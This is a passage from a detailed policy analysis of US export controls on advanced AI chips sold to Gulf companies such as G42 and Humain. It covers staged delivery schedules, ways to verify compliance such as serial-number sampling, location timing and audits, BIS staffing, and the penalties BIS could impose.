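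For reporting, Chavez would consider making the Validated End-User programme compulsory for large or risky projects, once BIS has simplified it. He also wants officials to reassess a site's total size as it grows. In his example, an operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. Each change looks minor and compliant, but the site ends up far larger than anything officials reviewed.

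Several writers would also limit how much computing power goes abroad. Just Security suggested requiring big cloud companies to keep a large share of their AI chips in the United States. CNAS wants the largest clusters to stay under American control, possibly with Britain and Australia as partners, while American companies supply smaller amounts of computing power elsewhere. A percentage limit like the Diffusion Rule's 7% would suit Microsoft, which has data centres worldwide, but BIS would need to set a fixed ceiling for G42.

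Hussain's measure is flawed because it could punish honesty. An Emirati customs service that investigated every rumour would record more suspected diversions than one that ignored them. Hussain does propose regular intelligence assessments, which would give the Emiratis time and information to answer American concerns. BIS could improve the measure by counting only confirmed cases and being more lenient about those the buyer itself reported.

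### Why publish the tests

A threat to withhold chips works best if the buyer knows what would trigger it. G42 presumably knows its own licence conditions, but its investors, its customers and the next Gulf company to apply do not. The Middle East Institute argues that other countries could use public standards as a framework for their own deals.

Chavez argues that Washington rarely explains whether it has restricted a country for political, technical or precautionary reasons, and that this annoyed close partners when the Diffusion Rule left them out of the top tier. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that opaque deals had repeatedly delayed exports and linked the sales to Trump's perceived corruption. Published tests would help with both problems, because an official who failed G42 could cite a line in a regulation.

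BIS could publish the standard but keep its inspection dates and methods secret, which would make it harder for cheats to prepare. Tax authorities similarly publish the tax code but not their criteria for choosing whom to audit.

### Open conditions for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already published conditions of this kind for China, which it trusts far less. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, ended the presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China and Macau. BIS now reviews each application individually if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions.

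| Subject | China rule, January 2026 | G42 and Humain licences, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | For each product, no more than half the computing power shipped to US customers | Up to 35,000 GB300s each |
| American supply | No delay to US orders | Unpublished |
| Customers | Screening procedures, plus a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places | Unpublished |
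| Model weights | A cloud operator may not pass weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | Unpublished |
| Site security | The exporter must describe it | "Rigorous", otherwise unpublished |
| Outside testing | An independent US laboratory checks a sample from every shipment | Unpublished |

The table is a little unfair to the Gulf licences because it compares two individual licences with a regulation for all applicants. A licence for a Chinese buyer could also contain secret terms. Still, the comparison does show that BIS can disclose its requirements for buyers and keep the power to refuse them.

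The China rule would be a poor template for releasing chips in batches that buyers must earn. BIS set no minimum standard for site security. The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims, but its test does not show who uses them later. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters who relied on it then lose the easier review until they find another. The rule has no similar penalty for a Chinese buyer that breaks its promises, and a good record does not earn a larger allowance.

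Its volume limit would also do little to restrict shipments to the Gulf. Feith cited an estimate that put 2026 production at 6.89 million B300-class chips. If American customers received even half of those, a 50% limit would allow about 1.7 million to go abroad, more than three times the UAE's reported yearly cap.

### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an illustration, and no government or think tank has proposed it. It combines the demands above and covers only chips that G42 owns. The batches would come at least nine months apart, and BIS would have 30 days to decide on each.

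| Batch | New GB300s | Running total in H100 equivalents | Test before delivery | If G42 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,000 | 87,500 | An outside assessor certifies the site's security and finds no Chinese equipment, builders or staff; G42 gives BIS its customer list | BIS holds the batch until G42 fixes the problem |
| 2 | 35,000 | 175,000 | G42 accounts for every chip in batch 1, and its logs show no barred customers | If more than 72 chips (one rack) are missing, or a barred customer appears, BIS holds the batch for six months and halves it |
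| 3 | 50,000 | 300,000 | The same checks on all chips; hired testers try and fail to copy a dummy model; 140 megawatts of matching American capacity is running | After a security failure, BIS waits for a successful retest; after a capacity shortfall, it cuts the batch in proportion |
| 4 | 40,000 | 400,000 | The same checks, plus a fresh review of whether G42's total is still safely behind the largest American clusters | BIS freezes the total and licenses only replacements |

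If investigators proved deliberate diversion at any stage, BIS would stop all deliveries, including replacements.

The first batch is the same size as the November 2025 licence. The third leaves G42 just below the Diffusion Rule's ceiling of 320,000 H100s, and the fourth brings it to 400,000, the number that worried Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. The 140 megawatts is what the first 70,000 chips would need at 2 kilowatts each. The penalties are guesses, chosen to give BIS options between ignoring a fault and ending the relationship.

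G42 would get 160,000 chips in a little over two years, about half of the 300,000 it could have expected by the end of 2027 under the reported deal. A separate rule would limit the share of their computing power that American companies could have in the UAE.

BIS could not run this schedule today, because G42 can buy without a licence until April 6, 2027. BIS would first have to restore the licence requirement or attach the conditions to a renewal. Chips G42 bought in the meantime should count towards the total. Otherwise G42 could stock up before April 2027 and then start again at batch 1.

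### Could anyone build a campus on these terms?

Supporters of shipping at scale would object that a campus takes years to build and nobody can finance one without knowing whether the chips will come. The Middle East Institute calls this "regulatory fog". Under the illustrative schedule, a 200-megawatt building with room for 100,000 chips would be 35% full after the first batch, 70% full after the second, and full only when the third arrived, at least 18 months after the first. G42 could rent the spare space to American companies or build in smaller stages, but either would cost it money.

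Much of the uncertainty comes from keeping the conditions secret rather than from delivering the chips in batches. A bank can estimate the chance that G42 will pass a published test, but it can't do much with a condition it has never seen. Even so, publishing the conditions gives only limited protection if the US government changes its policy, as it did when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

BIS may also be too slow. The American Security Project notes that the agency had layoffs in 2025 and lost $20 million from its budget. If BIS can't finish a review on time, a buyer that has done nothing wrong has to wait. Chavez, who wants much stricter oversight, warns that slow procedures favour Chinese competitors. He would start with basic safeguards and add to them later. A 30-day deadline would help, but someone still has to decide what happens when BIS misses it. If the batch then goes ahead automatically,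 it could ship without any check because the agency is understaffed.

### Who would refuse the fourth batch?

Critics reply that each approval makes the next refusal harder. By the fourth batch, the officials in charge would have approved three others, and refusing could make those decisions look careless. American AI companies might also be renting G42's chips by then, and Emirati money might be paying for data centres in Texas. Chavez warns that this kind of dependence could "invert leverage", leaving Washington with more to lose than the Gulf. Just Security pointed out in 2025 that the Emiratis could also retaliate by freezing payments, turning back to Chinese suppliers or even trying to seize the chips.

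Events since 2025 mostly support the critics. BIS stopped requiring licences for G42 in the July rule, before any second batch had shown whether it would refuse a licence. Just Security found no sign that the Emiratis made new security commitments in return, although Emirati officials had reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42.

This history shows how easily a government can give up leverage when it hasn't written down what it wants in exchange. Under a published schedule, a failed test would stop the batch unless an official signed a waiver, and Congress could ask why. Smaller penalties would help too, because an official who would never cancel a multibillion-dollar order might be willing to delay part of it. But a president who wanted to reward an ally could still scrap the schedule.

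Technical safeguards might extend the leverage to chips already in the Gulf. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (rebuilding.tech) proposes making exports conditional on such safeguards, including "offline licensing", which could limit how useful a chip is to the wrong user or in the wrong country. If it worked, BIS's leverage would no longer depend only on undelivered chips. Some of these mechanisms may need years of research, which would make them too late to protect the early batches.

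### Where the two camps could meet

The two camps already use similar language. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails" on the Gulf deals, according to The Cipher Brief, and Sacks spoke of "trust but verify". Both could probably accept published security standards, a ban on Huawei equipment, an outside assessment before a site opens and a deadline for BIS decisions. They might also agree on faster approval for chips that American companies own and run. CNAS offers another possible compromise, in which better safeguards on the chips themselves would justify larger exports.

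Supporters of scale would still reject a fixed cap on G42's total, because it would limit even a buyer with a perfect record. They would also dislike making deliveries depend on Emirati investments in China. Many critics would reject the fourth batch in the illustration whatever the tests found, and some would object to the third.

Developers and critics would also disagree about whether passing a check should guarantee the next batch. Developers want the guarantee because without it they could meet every condition and still have an empty building. Critics want Washington to stay free to refuse, because even if a buyer complies, the chips may be needed more at home or the Gulf may already have too many. BIS could guarantee deliveries up to a stated total and keep full discretion above it, but the two sides would then have to agree on the total.

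## What a compliance check could detect

Any rule that makes the next batch of chips depend on the buyer's behaviour assumes that someone can check that behaviour. It is fairly easy to detect that chips have left the building, but much harder to detect that an unauthorised customer is using chips still in their racks. David Sacks has suggested sending someone to count the chips, which would detect only missing ones. The conditions of G42's licence are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which checks it requires.

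### Counting a sample

BIS's usual method is the end-use check. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* describes it as a visit by an export control officer, a BIS official stationed abroad, to confirm that a foreign customer is who it claims to be. The visits cover recipients of American goods in general, so BIS can still inspect G42 even though the company no longer needs a licence.

At a large campus, the officer could check a sample of the chips. Suppose G42 has received all 35,000 GB300s allowed by its licence and 500 of them have disappeared. The officer picks serial numbers at random from the delivery list and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a 1 in 70 chance of being a missing chip, so the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes no missing ones is roughly (69/70)^*n*. The exact chance is slightly lower because the officer never picks the same chip twice.

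| Chips checked | Chance that all are present | Chance of finding at least one missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.7% | 76.3% |
| 300 | 1.3% | 98.7% |

The officer would almost certainly discover the loss of 500 GB300s by checking fewer than 1% of the chips. Together, those 500 have about two and a half times the computing power that BIS treats as "significant" in its November 2026 rule on remote access. Smaller thefts are harder to catch. If one rack of 72 chips were missing, a sample of 300 would reveal it about 46% of the time.

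These odds depend on spreading the sample across the whole site. G42's 35,000 chips would fill about 486 racks, and a thief would probably take whole racks rather than single chips, so 500 missing chips would mean about seven missing racks. An officer in a hurry who picked four racks from the list and checked all 288 chips in them would have less than a 6% chance of picking one of the missing seven. It would be better to walk past all 486 racks, looking for gaps, and then check a few chips in many of them.

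The officer also has to be sure that the chips are real. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly fooled auditors by moving labels onto fake servers. To read the number on a chip itself, the officer would have to switch off the server and open it, so they would more likely get the numbers from software on a machine the operator controls. Asking the servers to run a test calculation would help, because an empty server case can't run one.

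An honest operator will also have some chips missing, because chips break and are sent away for repair. If 100 of the 35,000 were away, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 58% of the time. The officer would then have to look at repair records before deciding that the operator had failed the check.

BIS could do all of this in 2026 with existing technology, a serial-number list and a few days on site, though the result would hold only for the day of the visit.

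### Following the paperwork

Shipping and serial-number records can cover every chip. An official in Washington could compare the serial numbers of chips that left the factory with customs documents and with the serial numbers G42 recorded on arrival. The method is mature, since sellers and buyers already keep much of this information for ordinary commercial reasons.

Comparing the supplier's records with the buyer's is a weak check because it relies on people to enter the right numbers. One of the accused in the Supermicro case, Wally Liaw, was an executive vice president and board member of the manufacturer, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. If the charges are true, the deception began with the supplier, and an official who compared the two sets of records might have found that they matched.

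Shipping records also don't show what happens to the chips after delivery. To learn that, BIS would need regular reports on the buyer's stock, which the July rule does not require from G42. BIS does ask for monthly reports on chips going to American companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

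### Locating chips from a distance

Location verification could check where chips are between visits. In the most common proposal, a secure server at a known address sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. The operator can't make the signal go faster, so a chip in China couldn't reply quickly enough to appear to be in Abu Dhabi.

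This test is good at identifying which country a chip is in but too imprecise to identify the building. It couldn't distinguish G42's campus from a warehouse in Dubai, for instance. A busy network can delay replies and make a chip seem farther away than it is. A chip that is switched off doesn't reply, so officials would need to decide how long to wait before sending an inspector. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could also leave a cheap device in Abu Dhabi to reply in the chip's place.

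The method is less mature than counting or record-keeping. The Diffusion Rule suggested timing signals of this kind, but no operator ever had to use them under the rule. In February 2026, G42 announced a system whose aims included the ability to "verify geolocation and physical control", but it did not name a technique or publish test results.

### The right chips and the wrong customer

A Chinese company could be training a model on the chips over the internet even if the officer finds every chip in the sample, the shipping records match and every chip replies within two milliseconds. Remote access doesn't move the hardware, so a count gives the same result whether the customer is a bank in Dubai or a front for a laboratory in Shenzhen. Even checking all 35,000 chips wouldn't show the officer who was using them.

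The forbidden customer might also be a small part of the business. BIS's threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to about 200 GB300s, which would fit in three of the 486 racks. Measuring the site's electricity use wouldn't expose that customer, because chips training a model for an American company use a lot of power too.

Inspectors would have to find out who the customers are and what they are doing. Customer screening deals with the first question. Before opening an account, the operator looks up the customer's company registration and owners and checks the names against blacklists. The Bureau of Industry and Security now expects data centres to perform "robust due diligence", including on "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to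 D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) had already advised chip exporters to trace a customer's ultimate beneficial owners, the people who really control it.

Banks have done similar checks for years, so operators don't need to invent the procedure. But screening relies on documents the customer supplies. A shell company in Singapore with a local director may have excellent paperwork, and a genuine customer can resell its computing time to someone unknown to the operator. The November rule covers indirect access, but the operator has to discover it first. Stan reports that US officials already suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips.

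The rule gives operators mixed incentives. Morrison Foerster points out that exporters need a licence only if they have "knowledge" that the chips will serve such a customer. An operator that investigates thoroughly could therefore lose a client it might have kept if a superficial check had found nothing. The duty to do robust due diligence is supposed to prevent superficial checks, but it will work only if someone reviews how well the operator has carried it out.

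### What usage logs add

Usage logs record which account used which chips and for how long. Cloud companies need them for billing, so logging is a mature technology. A compliance check can compare the logs with what a customer says about its business. If a small trading company rents 2,000 GPUs for two months and runs them day and night, someone should ask what it is using them for.

Training a large model also leaves a fairly recognisable pattern, because many chips run under heavy load for weeks and constantly exchange results. Semafor reported in October 2025 that G42's data centres collect measurements of everything that happens inside them, including changes in computing load that might mean a customer is building a worryingly large model. This check is sensible, but it can't identify the person behind the account, and it is less useful against a customer who runs finished models, since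 many legitimate businesses do the same.

A customer can also stay below the threshold by splitting its work between unconnected data centres, because BIS doesn't add up their computing power. A Chinese company could rent 150 GB300s from G42 and another 150 from an unrelated cloud company, and neither operator would need a licence to serve it. Both operators' logs would correctly show a customer below the threshold.

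Logs also don't normally include the data a customer is processing. To tell whether a job was weapons research or weather forecasting, an inspector would need to look inside it, and OpenAI would be very unlikely to let G42 or BIS do that with its jobs. The Emiratis have similar worries. Semafor reported that G42 built its secure systems partly out of concern about a 2018 American law that can compel cloud companies to hand over customer data stored abroad. G42 now has to let the US government see into those systems.

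The larger problem is that the operator keeps the logs. If G42 wanted to hide a customer, its staff could delete that customer's entries or record them under another name. BIS doesn't routinely receive these logs under the July rule, so it would probably have to hear about the customer from someone else before it knew which entries to ask for.

### G42's existing system

G42 says its American chips operate inside a Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of security controls and procedures. It lists physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and measures to separate the chips from its other systems. It says these controls align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. That standard is respectable, but saying that controls align with its principles is a weaker claim than saying that they passed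 an independent assessment against it.

Semafor reported that the servers in G42's data centres are physically separate from the security cameras and cooling equipment, so an attacker can't use a badly protected camera to reach them. It also reported that all of the hardware comes from Western countries and that Chinese nationals may not work in the data centres. An inspector could confirm most of this on a visit.

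The RTE seems to be running. Bloomberg reported that the State Department called it "already operational" after the March 2026 meeting of the US-UAE working group, though the department also praised G42's "progress" in building it. The most likely explanation is that the system works at existing sites and G42 is extending it to new ones.

The RTE's official status is less clear. In November 2025, G42 described the system as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, which could mean that BIS examined and approved it or that somebody judged it to meet BIS's guidelines. Three months later, G42 instead wrote that it had developed the RTE "under the guidance of" the American and Emirati governments. BIS has not published an approval, but it licensed up to 35,000 chips for G42, so officials presumably found the system acceptable. Outsiders can't see what officials tested or whether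 they asked for changes.

### The system G42 has promised

On February 23, 2026, G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" the second system, the Assurance Compute Framework. It has two main parts. One is a "common operating picture", a shared view of where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The other is cryptographic tracking of how much computing the chips do.

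G42 has not published a technical design. In a typical system of this kind, each chip or server would sign its usage records with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that nobody had altered them. This would be an improvement on ordinary logs, which the operator can edit. G42 also promises "token-level tracking", which could mean two things. If a token is a fragment of text that an AI model processes, tracking tokens would measure how much work the model did. If it is a digital pass that authorises a job, tracking tokens could show who had permission to run the job.

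Even a perfect version would not detect everything. A signature shows that a record has not been altered, but if a front company opened the account, the signed record will contain the front company's name. A chip that G42 never registered wouldn't appear in the shared view, so someone would still have to visit the data centre and count the chips.

Combs reported that Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state who praised the plan as a pilot, told a House hearing the day after the announcement that the shared view could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters. G42 had only just promised to build this system, on what Helberg called "a voluntary basis", so it could delay the system or reduce its scope without breaking any published rule.

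Later statements were more cautious. Helberg had told the committee that G42 had "agreed to build" the common operating picture. In its account of the March meeting, the State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" one, according to Bloomberg. Yet G42 had written in November 2025 that its chip licence built on a common operating picture the two countries had already developed, though it may have meant only a shared understanding between governments. When G42 welcomed the July rule, it mentioned its "rigorous safeguards" but not the new framework.

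| Part of G42's systems | Latest public status | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls, staff screening and logging | Running, according to G42 and the State Department | Visiting US officials and, in part, American tenants |
| Remote checks on chip location | Planned in February 2026 | US officials, if G42 gives them the replies or lets them run the server |
| Cryptographic tracking of computing | Planned in February 2026 | Anyone G42 gives the records and public keys |
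| Shared view for US officials | Under discussion in spring 2026 | US officials, once it exists |

The last column does not list the general public or G42's competitors. G42 has good reasons to keep some security details private, but it could publish an outside assessor's conclusions.

Senate Banking Democrats complain that G42 is defining its own standards. That is a less fair criticism of the RTE, because NIST, a US government agency, wrote the catalogue that G42 cites. It is much more persuasive about the new framework, where G42 could end up deciding what counts as authorised use, which chips appear in the shared view and what triggers an alarm. BIS could largely answer the objection by writing those definitions itself and receiving the records directly from the chips, while leaving G42 to build the software.

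### An auditor who can compare the records

An independent audit has the best chance of finding a forbidden remote user, because an auditor can compare records that a dishonest operator would have to falsify separately. The auditor might choose 50 customers, trace their owners from scratch and compare what they paid with the computing time in the logs. If three racks had been in use for a month and nobody had paid for them, G42 would have to explain why. The auditor could also interview staff and hire testers to try to break in.

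A front company that pays its bills on time could still pass the comparison, and the auditor might have no better information about its real owners than G42 did. Intelligence agencies sometimes have better information, from intercepted messages or informants, but they may be reluctant to share it with a private auditor. Audits also tend to happen once a year, so a customer could train its model and close the account before the next one.

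Security audits are routine in the cloud industry, but the Gulf lacks a public standard for auditing AI chip users and a rule about who appoints the auditor. The Diffusion Rule's yearly outside certification never came into use. G42 promises a high standard of "auditability" without naming an auditor. If G42 chooses and pays its own auditor, it can look for a lenient one.

Government inspectors can have conflicting interests too. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that some of BIS's end-use checks on firearms exports were carried out by staff from the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports. BIS had given them no guidance, so GAO concluded that BIS could not be reasonably sure they were qualified or impartial. The same problem could arise at a chip campus if BIS ran short of its own officers and borrowed staff from an agency that promotes exports.

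### The inspectors BIS has

In the 2025 fiscal year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 54 before shipment and 1,786 afterwards. Export control officers stationed abroad did about 88% of them. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that there were 12 of these officers in June 2025, which works out at about 135 checks each over the year, or more than two a week. They also had to cover everything else BIS controls, not just chips.

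Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* identifies the 25 overseas enforcement officials in Kessler's testimony as export control officers, so the number of these officers had roughly doubled by July 2026. At least one works in the UAE, since BIS mentioned an officer there in its July rule, but BIS has not published how many staff it has in the country.

BIS's summary of its checks does not include a failure rate. The State Department runs a similar programme for arms exports, called Blue Lantern. Just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 had unfavourable results, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. This suggests that visits can find problems when inspectors know where to look. The share of all arms buyers who cheat may be lower, because officials probably investigate suspicious deals more often.

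In 2025 CEPA called BIS "understaffed, underfunded, and poorly equipped", and the agency's own budget request largely supports that description. Torres Trade Law puts BIS's 2026 budget at $235 million and its 2027 request at $450 million. The request would expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and its budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to Kessler. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would give BIS $414.2 million, about three quarters more than in 2026, according to the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

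Even the current staff might be enough to count chips at G42. One officer could visit the main campus every three months and check 300 chips each time without neglecting the rest of the country. Tracing shell companies and reading months of usage logs would take far more work, from people with different skills. According to Mondaq, BIS has asked for 57 more enforcement analysts and 38 engineers and technical experts. It would still have to recruit and train them, so few are likely to be ready before G42's approval expires in April 2027.

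## What a failed check would trigger

No public document specifies an automatic penalty for a Gulf buyer that fails a compliance check. Pietsch's summary of the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain includes no consequence for a breach. The July 2026 rule, as published in the Federal Register, has no such penalty either. It sets out how a company joins the approved-entity list, but not how BIS would remove one. G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts, whether or not they have complied.

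The unpublished licences may contain penalties, as Microsoft's private contract with G42 does.

The November 2026 rule on remote access comes closest to a public threat. Data centres that were already selling significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule. The phrase doesn't specify whether an operator would lose one shipment or all of them, so the result of a failed check depends on which of its general powers BIS chooses to use.

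### The powers BIS already has

| Power | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend or revoke a licence | BIS | At once, without notice |
| Refuse the next licence | BIS, with the Defense, Energy and State departments | Up to 90 days, with pauses |
| Tell a seller by letter that it needs a licence for one buyer | BIS or the Entity List committee | When the seller receives the letter |
| Amend the approved-entity list | BIS, with no published procedure for removals | Potentially the same day |
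| Put a buyer on the Unverified List | BIS | The process starts after 60 days if a check hasn't happened |
| Put a buyer on the Entity List | A committee of four or five departments | A vote within 30 days of a proposal |
| Issue a temporary denial order | BIS | At once, for up to 180 days, renewable |
| Impose a fine | BIS or a criminal court | Usually months or years |

BIS's first and simplest power is to revise, suspend or revoke any licence without warning, under Part 750 of the export regulations, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. If the chips are already at sea, it can order the ship to unload them or bring them back. BIS doesn't need to prove a breach. In a 2011 amendment, *Export Administration Regulations*, it explained that it could also revoke a licence to protect an American interest that arises later, "including a foreign policy interest". This gives officials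 great freedom, but a buyer that loses a shipment may not know whether the cause was a failed check or a diplomatic quarrel.

Refusing the next licence takes longer. BIS has nine days to begin processing an application, and the other departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that misses its deadline is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case can go through three levels of review and then to the president, all within 90 days. Time spent on some inspections and negotiations doesn't count towards these limits, which helps explain how reviews can last much longer. If BIS decides to refuse, the applicant has 20 days to respond, and the refusal normally becomes final on the 45th day.

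A refusal also has no effect until the buyer needs another licence, and licences generally last four years. If Humain has received only part of its 35,000 chips, there may be no new application to refuse, and BIS would have to suspend the existing licence instead.

BIS can restrict sales to a buyer without publishing anything. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the Entity List procedures, provides for an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company individually of a restriction. BIS could send Nvidia one requiring a licence for any further sale to a particular buyer. The public might learn of the letter only if Nvidia disclosed it.

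### When the inspector can't get in

The Unverified List names buyers whose reliability BIS has been unable to confirm. According to *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, BIS can list a company that can't show what happened to its goods, or one whose government won't allow the inspection. In the first case, an officer might ask G42 for 300 serial numbers and get no explanation for a dozen missing chips.

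BIS set deadlines for these inspections in an October 2022 memo. If an inspection hasn't taken place within 60 days of a request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, JD Supra reports. If the host government caused the delay and still hasn't cooperated 60 days after that listing, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List.

Suppose BIS had asked to inspect G42 on July 10, 2026, the day the new rule took effect, and the Emirati government had refused. BIS would have started the first process on September 8. Even if it had listed G42 that day, the second process would have begun only on November 7. The committee could then have taken until December 7 to vote, which would have given G42 five months to keep ordering chips.

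Adding G42 to the Unverified List would barely slow those orders. When a listed company buys something that doesn't need a licence, the seller only has to obtain a signed statement first, in which the company promises to obey the export rules and cooperate with checks on anything it received in the previous five years. Listed companies also face restrictions on licence exceptions, but the July rule removed the licence requirement for G42's chips, so on a plain reading those restrictions wouldn't stop the orders. The listing could even improve oversight, because G42 would have to promise in writing to cooperate with checks, and the July rule doesn't require that promise.

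Companies can get off the list by letting BIS complete the inspection. BIS removed 27 companies in one round after verifying them, according to the law firm Wiley's *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. FinIntegrity describes the list as a warning to exporters rather than a punishment, and says BIS removed a Saudi company in October 2024.

### The heavier penalties

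The Entity List is much harsher. A seller needs a licence for the goods named in a company's entry whenever that company is the purchaser, the final recipient, an end user or a middleman who takes delivery. According to BIS, almost no licence exceptions apply, but the agency can choose the licence requirements and the policy for reviewing applications in each entry. An entry for G42 could therefore cover AI chips but not office computers.

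The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments vote on each listing, and Treasury joins them where appropriate. They can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. If Treasury did not take part, State, Defense and Energy could outvote Commerce and list G42. Defense and Energy had no formal role in approving buyers under the July rule, so this would be their best chance to object. Commerce could still appeal through two higher committees to the president.

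A denial order goes further and bars a company from taking part in exports subject to US rules. BIS can issue a temporary one to prevent an imminent violation, according to eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*. It can also deny export privileges after certain criminal convictions, and Part 750 allows a ban on new licence applications for up to ten years in such cases.

The Export Control Reform Act caps the civil fine for each violation at about $300,000, adjusted upwards for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $1.5 billion shipment, that could be $3 billion. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million for each violation and up to 20 years in prison for an individual. BIS would have more trouble collecting from a company that keeps its money and managers abroad than from one with offices in America.

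### The same breach at three data centres

If BIS learned in January 2027 that a Shenzhen-based company was using 1,000 GB300s without a licence, the consequences would depend heavily on whose chips they were. That many GB300s have about five times the computing power that BIS treats as significant.

If a Humain data centre in Saudi Arabia failed a check, BIS could suspend the licence the same day. The exporter usually holds the licence, so the order would go to the seller rather than to Humain. Deliveries of any remaining chips would stop, and the breach would count against the next application. Humain would have no way to get the chips without a licence. It would be the easiest of the three buyers to punish through staged release, although BIS has not published what Humain would have to do to resume deliveries.

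G42 would be harder to act against, since it doesn't need a licence that BIS could suspend. The security and reporting conditions in its November 2025 licence probably ended in July, even for chips it received under that licence, because a clause in Part 750 releases a foreign buyer from licence conditions once the same goods can go to it without a licence. The clause doesn't revive the old conditions if the exemption later expires. BIS can still punish earlier violations, and the general export rules still cover the chips.

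BIS does have a quick option under the November rule. The approved-entity list doesn't override restrictions on particular users and uses, so a seller that knows about the Shenzhen customer needs a licence to send any more chips to that data centre. BIS could make sure the seller knows by writing to it. This licence requirement is the nearest thing to an automatic trigger in the current rules, but it covers only the data centre concerned and any others linked to it. G42 could keep buying for an unconnected site, or drop the customer and argue that the requirement no longer applied.

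To stop all chips for G42, BIS could remove both G42 and Core42, which have separate entries, from the approved-entity list. It put the July rule into force immediately and without public comment, and the same legal exemption should let it remove names just as fast. It would also have to suspend whatever remained of G42's 2025 licence, or sellers might go back to using it. If American investors had bought G42 by then, a new licence would be necessary anyway, because Part 750 requires a new application when a company named on a licence changes owners.

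The third data centre belongs to an American hyperscaler. Its approval has no expiry date, so BIS can't wait for it to run out. BIS could take the company off the list, but the ordinary legal penalties would probably matter more. American investigators can demand the company's records and question its staff, and prosecutors can charge anyone who knowingly broke the law. A denial order is very unlikely, because it could stop the company from supplying its data centres worldwide. A large fine and outside audits are more likely. Staged release adds little pressure to comply, because the company would already lose far more from penalties in the US than from losing a batch of chips in Abu Dhabi.

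### Who else would lose chips

One buyer's breach would not automatically stop deliveries to other buyers. Humain's licence has no legal connection to G42's approval, and BIS could remove Microsoft from the Emirati list and leave Oracle on it.

At the shared campus in Abu Dhabi, removing one company from the list could affect another company's deliveries. Under the July rule, the final recipient and every end user must be on the list, but the purchaser doesn't have to be. If BIS removed G42, the company could still pay for chips that went directly to OpenAI for OpenAI's own use. But Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE. If G42 is also the final recipient, its removal would mean that OpenAI's next delivery needed a licence too.

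An Entity List entry would cause more disruption, because it also applies when the listed company is only the purchaser. It might also cover G42's subsidiaries. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. BIS then suspended that change until November 9, 2026. Unless BIS extended the suspension, a listing would now cover any subsidiary in which G42 owns half or more. A landlord that provides only a building and electricity probably isn't a party to the export, so Microsoft could keep receiving chips in a G42 building as long as it took delivery itself.

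The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also penalise the whole country if the Emirati government tolerated evasion. In its November rule, BIS threatened such countries with import restrictions, new chip licence requirements or a lower export status. If BIS moved the UAE back to its old status, American companies could again need licences for their chips there. BIS could spare them with an exemption like the one it gave American companies in Singapore and four other countries in November, in which case the penalty would fall mostly on Emirati companies.

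A penalty that also hits OpenAI and Microsoft would hurt the UAE more, and so might be a stronger deterrent, but it would give two powerful American companies a reason to lobby against it.

### Chips that have already arrived

Withholding a batch does not recover chips already delivered, because American officials can't remove servers from Abu Dhabi unless the Emirati government agrees. If BIS halted deliveries after the third batch in the illustrative schedule, G42 would still have 120,000 GB300s and could keep serving its existing customers.

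It could lose support for those chips, though. An Entity List entry that covered everything subject to US export rules would stop unlicensed deliveries of:

- replacement chips, circuit boards and networking equipment;
- restricted software, including some updates to the code that runs the hardware;
- technical help that involves controlled information.

Software that anyone can download freely generally falls outside the export rules, and G42 could keep using whatever it had already installed, so the effects would build up over time. If 5% of the working chips failed each year and G42 couldn't replace any, a cluster of 35,000 would still have about 28,500 after four years, by which time many of the chips would be obsolete anyway. Missing security updates could become a problem sooner, but withholding them could also make it easier for hackers to steal American models, which the US is worried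 about.

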